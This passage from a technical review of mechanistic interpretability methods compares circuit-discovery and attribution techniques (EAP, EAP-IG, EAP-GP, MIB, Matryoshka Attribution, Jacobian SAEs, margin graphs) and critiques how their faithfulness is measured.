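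A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer. Suppose some heads add 6 to the logit difference, others subtract 2, and the counterfactual value is 0. The full model has a logit difference of 4, and a circuit with only the helpful heads has 6, so its faithfulness is 1.5. This circuit does the task better than the model but describes the model less well, because it omits the heads that subtract. IOI has such negative heads, and Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score so that the circuit can include them.

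### From patching each edge to scoring them all

Conmy and colleagues had automated the search a year earlier, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the logits. It sets one edge at a time to its counterfactual value and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Deleted edges stay deleted, so ACDC tests each later edge in an already pruned model. On Greater-Than, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand.

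ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced these runs with edge attribution patching (EAP). They compared the two methods by how much of a hand-found circuit each one selected and how many other edges it included. EAP did better overall and used a small fraction of the compute.

Unlike ACDC, though, EAP computes every score in the intact model, so no score accounts for the other edges that will be missing when the circuit runs. Measuring overlap with a hand-found circuit can't show whether this matters. Overlap is also a good test only if the hand-found circuit is correct, and it isn't even settled which MLPs belong to the IOI circuit.

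### High overlap with zero faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues ran EAP's circuits and found that high overlap with a hand-found circuit did not guarantee high faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, because the smaller ones lacked one essential edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP. At 100 and 200 edges, EAP had also chosen so many heads with no input that removing dead ends left an empty circuit.

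Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG. They move the token embeddings in $K$ steps from the counterfactual prompt $s'$ to the clean prompt $s$, and average the gradient over the blended prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{K}(s - s')\right)$$

Five integration steps were enough for EAP-IG to give the crucial edge in subject–verb agreement a high score. In naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP's at every size. On Greater-Than, the gain was about 0.1 for small circuits. EAP-IG didn't help on IOI, where both methods levelled off near 0.6 faithfulness, while circuits built from actual patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

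EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP even though it estimates the edges' patching effects hardly any more accurately overall. Its total error was about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the ranking from real patching. It did better only among the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes do the most harm. Most of the other 32,000 edges barely matter to the task, so their order has little effect on the circuit. The error measures of the previous section can therefore improve without the circuit improving, and vice versa.

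Real patching scores didn't always give the best circuit either. In the hypernymy task, the model reads "diamonds, and other" and should continue with a category such as "gems". One version of EAP-IG uses the change in the whole output distribution as its loss. Its circuit with 2,000 edges reached full faithfulness, and neither circuit built from patching scores came close at that size. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may score well because it lacks important heads that work against the right answer.

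Overlap is just as unreliable for comparing tasks. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming countries share 58% of the components in their union. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. A symmetric measure of overlap cannot predict this difference because it gives the same value in both directions.

### The saturation argument

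EAP-IG still follows a straight line between two prompts, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that much of this line can be uninformative. They traced the gradient for one edge on IOI and found it close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line, where the loss is saturated. With five steps, only the points at 0.4 and 0.6 lie well inside the informative part.

Their method, EAP-GP, chooses its path by looking at the model. It starts at the clean activation $\gamma_0$ and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the model's output $G$ closest to its output at the counterfactual activation $x'$:

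$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\|G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\|^2$$

It then averages the gradient of the loss over these points and multiplies the result by the change in activation, as EAP-IG does. The table gives results for GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed, which leaves about 810 edges.

| Method | Faithfulness on IOI | Seconds | Faithfulness on Greater-Than | Seconds |
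|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

The improvement on IOI is large, but saturation may not explain it. An exact integral correctly adds nothing to the score for a flat stretch of the path, because the loss doesn't change there. Only a coarse sum is inaccurate, and using more points would fix it. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change, whereas an integral along its own path would multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point.

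Hanna and colleagues had already tried averaging just two gradients, one at each end of the path, where Zhang, Dong and colleagues found saturation. EAP-IG beat this shortcut on only one of six tasks, though the shortcut should have failed if both ends were usually flat. The edge that Zhang, Dong and colleagues plotted may be unusual, or saturation may often affect just one end.

EAP-GP's faithfulness on IOI also dipped when the circuit grew from 2.5% to 2.8% of the edges. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that choosing edges by absolute score included harmful ones. The result of a comparison at one circuit size therefore depends on which size the researchers choose.

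The selected edges can also depend on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) reran EAP-IG on resampled and paraphrased prompts and with different settings, and the resulting circuits varied a lot in structure. A circuit with a high faithfulness score may therefore be one of many that would have scored about as well, so we should be less confident in its individual edges than we might be from the score alone.

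### A common benchmark

The studies so far used different tasks, sizes and selection rules. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with fixed prompts, counterfactuals and models, and a leaderboard that scores submissions on a hidden test set. They measure each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reduce the curve to two numbers:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

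where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve and rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. It penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as much as for doing worse, so 0 is the ideal. These are some of the CMD scores from the original study:

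| How the edges are scored | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions (easy), Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too costly |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (blended activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
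| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both measures in 2025. Methods that select whole components did badly because selecting a component includes all of its outgoing edges, which count towards the circuit's size.

On Qwen, circuits built from exact effects, measured by patching, surprisingly scored much worse than circuits built from gradient estimates of the same effects. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that even exact effects describe only one edge at a time.

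They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance is 0.5. Real patching scored 0.28, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.71. The method with the best average faithfulness was therefore no better than plain EAP at finding the true edges.

CMD barely reflects how well a method finds the small circuits that researchers most want. The integral weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges get a tenth of the weight. A method whose circuits failed completely at every measured size up to 2% and were perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 small.

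The current leader is a method that learns its ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component or edge a score $s_i$ and train the scores by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size $n$ and converts the scores into weights

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_n)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $c_n$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $n$. Every part then outputs a blend of its current value, with weight $\alpha_i$, and its counterfactual value, with weight $1-\alpha_i$. Because $n$ keeps changing, the same ranking has to work at all sizes. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores after one step of plain gradient descent are, on average, a form of integrated gradients. The later steps go beyond this, because they use the scores learned so far to decide which parts to ablate before taking the next gradient.

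In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would score about 1. The winning circuits therefore move the logit difference several times further from its fully ablated value than the full model does, because they were trained to maximise it. Without the CMD score, it is hard to tell how well they describe the model.

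Arora and colleagues recognise that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. They propose a second measure, compactness, based on how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one. It averages over the logarithm of size, which gives small circuits more weight. Their method has the highest compactness for some kinds of unit and comes slightly behind integrated gradients for others. It can overtake integrated gradients if training draws small sizes more often, but this lowers CPR somewhat.

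In their comparison, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned ranking mainly on MLP blocks and hardly at all on attention heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found the same weakness when they compared attribution patching with real patching in GPT-2 Large.

### Circuits of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the same approach to SAE features. They estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients, kept the features above a threshold, and mean-ablated the rest. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 features recovered most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the model's performance.

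The comparison overstates how well the features perform, because their circuits could also include error terms, which contain whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each error term is a whole vector, so it can hold far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms, performance dropped sharply.

To test completeness, they ablated the circuit and measured the faithfulness of what remained. Removing only a few features eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error terms in place, while achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds. The selected features are therefore necessary, though this is only the weaker kind of completeness test described in the first section.

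### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that explaining a behaviour with SAE features still takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. They instead trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A node in their circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or a write to one channel of the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

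They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Gradient descent finds these circuits, but it doesn't rank the nodes by a single gradient. Each node $i$ has a trainable number $\tau_i$ that switches it on or off. In effect, its activation $x_i$ becomes

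$$x_i \;\mapsto\; H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. Since $H$ is flat on both sides of its jump, its true gradient would never move $\tau_i$, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth sigmoid instead.

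Gao and colleagues also tried simply keeping the nodes with the highest gradient attribution, but the learned switches gave far smaller circuits at every target loss. As in Matryoshka Attribution, the switches are trained on gradients computed with many nodes already ablated, so the training can respond to how the remaining nodes work together.

On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in dense models of similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head then attends to the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit uses about a fifth of their connections.

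Passing the mean-ablation test is only limited evidence for a circuit, because training selected the nodes under the same kind of ablation. Gao and colleagues also ran 256 pruning jobs per model and task to tune the settings, and then rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits to lower its loss. They say they are unsure whether this last step is justified in general.

Gao and colleagues also ran tests that are harder to pass through fitting alone. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task. In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause errors, and a very long list should do the same by diluting it. Both changes caused errors in the full,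 unpruned model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low loss under ablation, because Gao and colleagues predicted failures on prompts that weren't used in the pruning.

The bracket explanation is incomplete, however. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Their short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which account for another 1,217 edges to the rest of the network.

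Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing requires, first, that swapping two values of a node doesn't affect performance if the explanation treats them as equivalent. To approximate this, they allowed each node only two values, and the circuits passed on some tasks but not on others. Second, nodes outside the circuit must be able to take any value they have on real data without affecting performance. In early trials, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

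Gao and colleagues argue that using the weaker test makes little difference, because unnatural activations should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. Mean ablation is therefore more likely to make a circuit look too large than too small. This argument is less convincing for their own circuits, because their training searches for sets of nodes that do well with everything else at its mean, so it will tend to find any cases where the unnatural values help.

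Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation to activation patching because it gives more complete circuits. In one task, the model has to continue a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string, so it has to find where the program defined the variable. The two prompts in a pair define the variable differently but use the same name for it. Activation patching therefore leaves every component that carries the name unchanged, and a circuit can omit all of them and still score perfectly. Mean ablation replaces activations with their average over the pretraining data, which erases the name, so the circuit has to include the components that copy it. Gao and colleagues found early on that activation patching gave better scores but unsatisfying circuits.

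The same objection applies to the EAP circuits and the MIB scores, which also use paired counterfactual prompts.

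## Whether a sparse Jacobian means sparse dependence between features

Each circuit in the previous section belongs to a single task. A more ambitious goal is a sparse description of a layer that holds for any text, in which each feature after the layer depends on only a few of the features before it. One way to look for such a description is to compute the layer's Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output feature with respect to every input feature. If most of its entries are near zero, the layer looks sparse.

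Sparse dependence always gives a sparse Jacobian, because if an output never depends on an input, the derivative between them is zero everywhere. The converse does not hold in general. A zero derivative at one point only means that a tiny change there has no effect, and a larger change could still have one. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, accept this but argue from experiments that the converse nearly holds in practice.

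A function with a threshold shows how it can fail. Suppose the score of an output feature depends weakly on an input feature $x$:

$$s = 0.95 + 0.03x$$

The output feature's value is $s$ if $s$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The score crosses the threshold at about $x = 1.67$.

| Change in $x$ | Derivative at the start | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4.5 to 3.5 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
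| From 2.5 to 1.5 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −1.025 |
| From 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.025 |

The derivative predicts the change correctly until the input crosses the threshold, after which its prediction is off by a factor of 34. In the last row, the derivative is exactly zero because the output feature is off, yet the input can switch it on. Averaging the slope along the path, as integrated gradients does, doesn't help. As the input moves from 2.5 to 1.5, the slope is 0.03 and then 0, so the average predicts a change of −0.025. This leaves out the jump at the threshold, which doesn't affect the slope on either side.

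### Training features to have a sparse Jacobian

Farnik and colleagues train two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. Both use the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest feature values on each token and sets all the others to zero. In most of their experiments $k$ is 32. The function they study takes the input features, decodes them into an activation, runs the MLP, and encodes the result as output features. If $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, the training loss is

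$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the usual SAE reconstruction errors for the MLP's input $x$ and output $y$. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises derivatives. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on Pythia-410M, the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the features preserved the model's performance almost as well.

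With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. TopK makes it manageable, because only 32 input and 32 output features are active, and Farnik and colleagues define the function so that every derivative involving an inactive feature is zero. That leaves 1,024 entries per token, given by

$$J = \left(W^{\text{enc}}_y W_2\right)\,\phi'(z)\,\left(W_1 W^{\text{dec}}_x\right)$$

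Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, $W^{\text{dec}}_x$ and $W^{\text{enc}}_y$ are the parts of the decoder and encoder that belong to active features, and $\phi'(z)$ contains the slopes of the neurons' activation functions. Training a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

A penalty on absolute values could shrink all the derivatives without making them sparser. To check, Farnik and colleagues compared norms that give different weights to small and large entries. They concluded that the Jacobian had become slightly smaller but most of the effect was real sparsity. They also found sparser Jacobians in trained models than in copies with random weights, and the penalty widened the gap, so the sparsity reflects something the model learned. But this comparison uses derivatives for both the trained and random models, so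 it can't show whether a small derivative means a weak dependence.

### Subtracting 1 from an input feature

To test that directly, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from one input feature at a time and measured the change in an output feature. The median value of an active input feature was 2.5, so this is a large intervention. If the relation is linear, the output should change by exactly the derivative. The change was very close to that for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M.

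They also traced the shape of the relation by varying one input over the normal range of feature values while holding the others fixed. Of 10,000 functions traced this way, 88% were linear, 10% had a jump like the one in the example above, and 2% had some other shape, usually close to linear.

In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, most of the failures were in a cluster containing 2.1% of the pairs, where the derivative was near zero but the output changed a lot. Another 0.4% of the pairs were scattered outliers. In the cluster, the input was usually close to a jump, and subtracting 1 moved the output feature into the flat region where its value is zero, as in the second row of the table above. The jumps must come from TopK in the output SAE, because Pythia's neurons have a smooth activation function and the decoder and encoder are otherwise linear.

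The 97.7% figure is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the test probably covered only features that were already active. Farnik and colleagues state this restriction for their sample of shapes, and it would make sense for the comparison with the Jacobian too, since they define all the other entries as zero. If so, the test would miss any input that switches on an inactive output feature.

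Second, many of the matches must be pairs in which the output barely changes. For half of the feature pairs in that layer of Pythia-410M, the average size of the derivative is below 0.0007. Subtracting 1 from the input should change the output by less than 0.0007, so predicting no change would be nearly as accurate as using the derivative.

Such pairs do matter for the claim of sparsity, which is about small derivatives. But the failures have to be compared with the number of strong connections, not with all the pairs. A cluster of 2.1% is about 21 of the 1,024 pairs on a token. Missing 21 edges is a serious omission if the token's sparse graph has only a few dozen strong ones. The missing edges can also have large effects. Among the strongest pairs that Farnik and colleagues illustrate, the derivatives peak at about 0.4, while an output feature that switches off loses its whole value.

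Because the penalty measures slopes but not jumps, training might even have turned gradual dependences into sudden ones. Farnik and colleagues instead found more linear functions than in ordinary SAEs. Some of that increase may be trivial, however, because a function that the penalty has flattened to a constant also counts as linear.

### Features that enter and leave

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested the same kind of prediction and counted every output feature, active or not. The SAEs encode the residual stream at consecutive layers, so the map from one set of features to the other includes attention and everything else the model computes between them. Most of the results come from public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, which keep 16 of 32,768 features active.

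The downstream SAE first gives every feature a score, and the 16 largest positive scores become the feature values. Li calls the distance that a feature's score must move before the feature switches on or off its margin. The usual attribution graph contains the derivative of each score with respect to each upstream feature. To predict an intervention, it adds the predicted score changes to the features that were active beforehand and leaves all the others at zero:

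$$\hat{z}^{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}$$

where $z$ is the vector of feature values before the intervention, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ is the vector of predicted score changes, and $P$ keeps only the entries of the features that were active before.

This prediction assumes that the same features stay active. When Li set one upstream feature to zero, the set of active downstream features changed in 74–89% of cases on five public pairs of SAEs. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared size of the change.

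A small intervention can have a large effect if it changes which features are active. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two features with the largest scores, and features A, B and C score 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. A and B are active. An intervention lowers B's score by 0.05, to 0.97, and leaves the other scores unchanged. C now has the second largest score, so its value rises from 0 to 1.00, while B's value falls from 1.02 to 0. The standard graph predicts a change of −0.05 in B and none in C.

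C's own score has a derivative of zero with respect to the intervention, but C switches on because a competitor's score fell. An inactive feature can therefore depend on an input that has no influence on its score. Li's data suggest that such cases are common. Given the true number of entering features, ranking by predicted increase in score found only 2.6% of them, ranking by closeness to the cutoff found 43%, and combining the two found 85%.

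### Selecting the active features again

Li's remedy, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives but applies TopK afresh to the predicted scores:

$$\hat{z}^{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\right)$$

where $p$ contains the scores of all the features before the intervention. In the example, the predicted scores are 5.00, 0.97 and 1.00, so the margin graph keeps A and C and gives the exact answer.

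Li divides the length of the error vector by the length of the true change, so a prediction of no change has an error of 1. The table gives the median error for three sizes of intervention. The last row is for a pair that uses the ReLU rule, which keeps every feature with a positive score.

| SAE pair | Standard, set to zero | Margin, set to zero | Standard, halved | Margin, halved | Standard, cut by 10% | Margin, cut by 10% |
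|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Li's own, Pythia-70M | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.866 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph is accurate when a feature is cut by 10%, which usually leaves the active set unchanged. For the TopK pairs, it is already poor when the feature is halved. Larger cuts barely increase the error, because the jump is about the same size whether a score passes the cutoff by a little or a lot.

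Applying TopK again matters because the intervention moves the cutoff. As a control, Li compared every predicted score with the cutoff from before the intervention. In the example, this would correctly remove B but wrongly leave C out, since C's score of 1.00 is below the old cutoff of 1.02. On the Pythia-70M pair, pooled across the three intervention sizes, the control had a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

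The margin graph is still a local estimate, and it becomes less accurate when an intervention removes several features together. On Li's own SAEs, its error rose from 0.287 for two features to 0.458 for 16. On the public pair, where 16 features are the whole active set, the standard graph had a slightly lower error (0.631) than the margin graph (0.670) when all 16 were removed. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error at 0.124 or below in all these cases. That method needs several derivative evaluations for each set of features, while the margin graph reuses the same evaluations for every set.

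For small enough interventions, Li does give a valid argument from the derivative to the effect of the whole change. The error in the predicted score of feature $j$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|e_j\|\,L_v\,\|v\|^2$$

where $e_j$ is the encoder's row for the feature, $v$ is the change to the upstream activation, and $L_v$ limits how fast the Jacobian changes along the way. (This is the curvature error of attribution patching again, applied to a score.) If a feature's predicted margin is larger than its own $\varepsilon_j$ plus the largest such error on the other side of the cutoff, the feature is certain to be on or off as predicted.

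Li had to estimate $L_v$ from three points on the path, so the check isn't a proof. It was never wrong on the held-out data, but it covered few of the cases that matter. For features set to zero on the Pythia-70M pair, it covered about 25% of all predictions that a feature would be on or off, and only 7% of the predictions that a feature would be on.

Running the layer again gives exact values, and for now it is also faster. On an A100 GPU, 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds this way and 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph.

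### Nonlinearity in the model and in the SAE

A success rate of 97.7% and a median error of 0.739 seem hard to reconcile partly because Farnik and colleagues count pairs, whereas Li compares whole vectors. For example, suppose the derivative predicts that an intervention on one input feature will change each of 32 active outputs by 0.01. If 31 of them change by that amount and the last drops from 1 to 0, the derivative is right for 97% of the pairs, but the relative error of the vector is 0.99.

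The failure rates are also closer than they look, because the 2.3% is per pair, not per intervention. With 32 active outputs, it means 0.7 failures per intervention on average, and if failures were independent, about half of all interventions would cause at least one. When Li halved features in SAEs that also keep 32 active, the active set changed in 76% of cases, though halving is a somewhat stronger intervention than subtracting 1 from a typical value of 2.5.

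Other design differences probably explain some of the remaining gap. Farnik and colleagues, unlike Li, trained their SAEs to have small derivatives. Farnik's function contains only an MLP, while Li's also includes attention and the residual connection, which carries a change in the upstream activation straight to the next layer. Li's error also includes the features that become active.

The two papers largely agree about the model itself. Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the model's layer is linear along the intervention, so its remaining error of 0.121 on the Pythia-70M pair comes entirely from the model's curvature. Most of the standard graph's error of 0.739 comes from the SAE's selection rule.

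Li's tests of corrections from earlier work also suggest that better derivatives hardly help unless the prediction accounts for the jumps. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, lowered the error only from 0.739 to 0.731 when the active set stayed fixed, but from 0.121 to 0.072 when Li selected the features again.

So a single layer of these small models responds almost linearly to a change in one feature, and the sharp thresholds come mainly from the SAE. This is consistent with the large errors Zhang and Wang found for attention heads, because they measured error in the model's final output, which depends on many more layers.

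The ReLU pair supports this account. A ReLU feature rises gradually from zero, so it switches on or off without a jump. Setting an upstream feature to zero still switched some downstream feature on or off in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The standard graph's median error was 0.075, about a tenth of its error on the TopK pairs. Li presents this as one instance of the mathematical difference between the two rules, since the SAEs also differ in their training. The ReLU SAE also had about 87 active features per token instead of 16, so removing one of them may have been a smaller intervention.

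Which features are active also depends partly on the random seed used in training. Li trained SAEs from several seeds and rewrote the graph of one in terms of another's features. The rewritten graph reproduced 0.85 of the original (measured by squared size) with all of the second SAE's features, but 0.47 with only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop. Some edges are therefore missing from a sparse graph only because a feature fell just short of the cutoff in that particular SAE.

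### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

If the jumps come from the SAE, predicting them correctly may not help to predict what the model does. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, using the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. For each intervention on an upstream feature, Li wrote predicted downstream feature values into the model at layer 4 and ran the remaining layers. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change that the real intervention caused. The figures are average errors in logits over 4,893 interventions, after Li dropped those with very small effects.

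| Downstream feature values written into the model | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact values | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worst, but even the exact values did worse than making no change. So the main problem is what the test writes into the model, rather than how well the margin graph predicts the features.

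An intervention changes both the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and the remainder, which is the error term in sparse feature circuits:

$$\Delta x = G\,\Delta z + \Delta r$$

where $G$ is the decoder, $\Delta z$ is the change in the feature values and $\Delta r$ is the change in the remainder. In the earlier example, a tiny shift in the scores removed B at a value of 1.02 and added C at 1.00. Unless B and C have nearly the same decoder direction, the reconstruction changes a lot while the activation barely moves, so the remainder has to change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

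Li found this pattern in the real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the entire change in the model's activation. The test kept the remainder from before the intervention, so nothing cancelled the excess. When Li used the exact feature values and the new remainder, the patch reproduced the model's behaviour exactly.

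The standard graph did best here because it leaves out the swaps, and this test favours any prediction that does so. The result covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, and it doesn't mean that the standard graph describes the features correctly.

The remainder matters even more when a graph spans several layers. Li predicted features two layers downstream by decoding the predicted features at the middle layer and passing the result on. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, and using the exact values of the middle features still gave an error of 0.996. The error was 0.053 when Li followed the derivatives through both layers without decoding in between.

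Whether a sparse Jacobian is misleading therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. If the claim is that an output feature depends on only three input features, a fourth input feature that can switch the output feature on refutes it, even if the switch barely changes the model's activation. If the claim is about how the model produces its answer, the same switch may hardly matter, and the researcher has to intervene and measure the model's output to find out.

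### Perturbing a multi-layer attribution graph

Researchers have also checked larger attribution graphs by intervening on their features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) developed these graphs for language models, and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted them to FLUX.1[schnell]. This model generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. It processes text and image in two streams that exchange information through attention.

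Mazur and colleagues replace each MLP by a transcoder, a wide network with few active features that predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then make the model linear around one prompt by freezing the attention weights, the scale in each normalisation and the set of active features. The contribution of a source feature $u$ to a target feature becomes

$$A_u = z_u\,(g \odot \gamma)^\top d_u$$

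where $z_u$ is the source's activation, $d_u$ is its decoder direction, $\gamma$ is a gate that scales the MLP's output, and $g$ is the gradient of the target's input, taken before its threshold. Because the target's threshold comes later, the graph can also describe a target that is switched off.

In the frozen model, these terms and the contributions from the prompt, the initial noise and the transcoders' errors add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. An intervention in the real model can change the attention weights, the normalisation and the active features together, so only an actual perturbation can test an edge. Mazur and colleagues perturbed the model by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen factor and generating the image again. In the experiments below, human annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

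The graphs contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. This suggests that the feature makes cats less likely to appear when the prompt asks for a dog. The results below are from 36 images per condition.

- Multiplying the cat features by −60 on cat prompts removed the cat in 88.9% of images.
- Multiplying the suppressor by −60 on dog prompts never produced a cat, as the graph predicted, because other features still carried the dog.
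- Multiplying the dog features by −60 removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one.
- Multiplying the dog features by −20 and the suppressor by −30 together turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images.

The last result is evidence for the negative edges, but not a clean test of them, because the strength of the intervention on the dog features also changed.

The graphs also predicted when an intervention would work. Across 20 target features in the image stream, the share of attribution from the text stream fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the cat features in the text stream during the first two steps removed the cat in 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

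These percentages measure how often the predicted kind of change appeared in the image. Unlike the experiments of Farnik and colleagues and of Li, these experiments don't test whether the size of an edge predicts the size of an effect. A factor of −60 is also far outside the range in which a derivative could be accurate. The image experiments support the direction of some strong edges, which is enough for steering the model.

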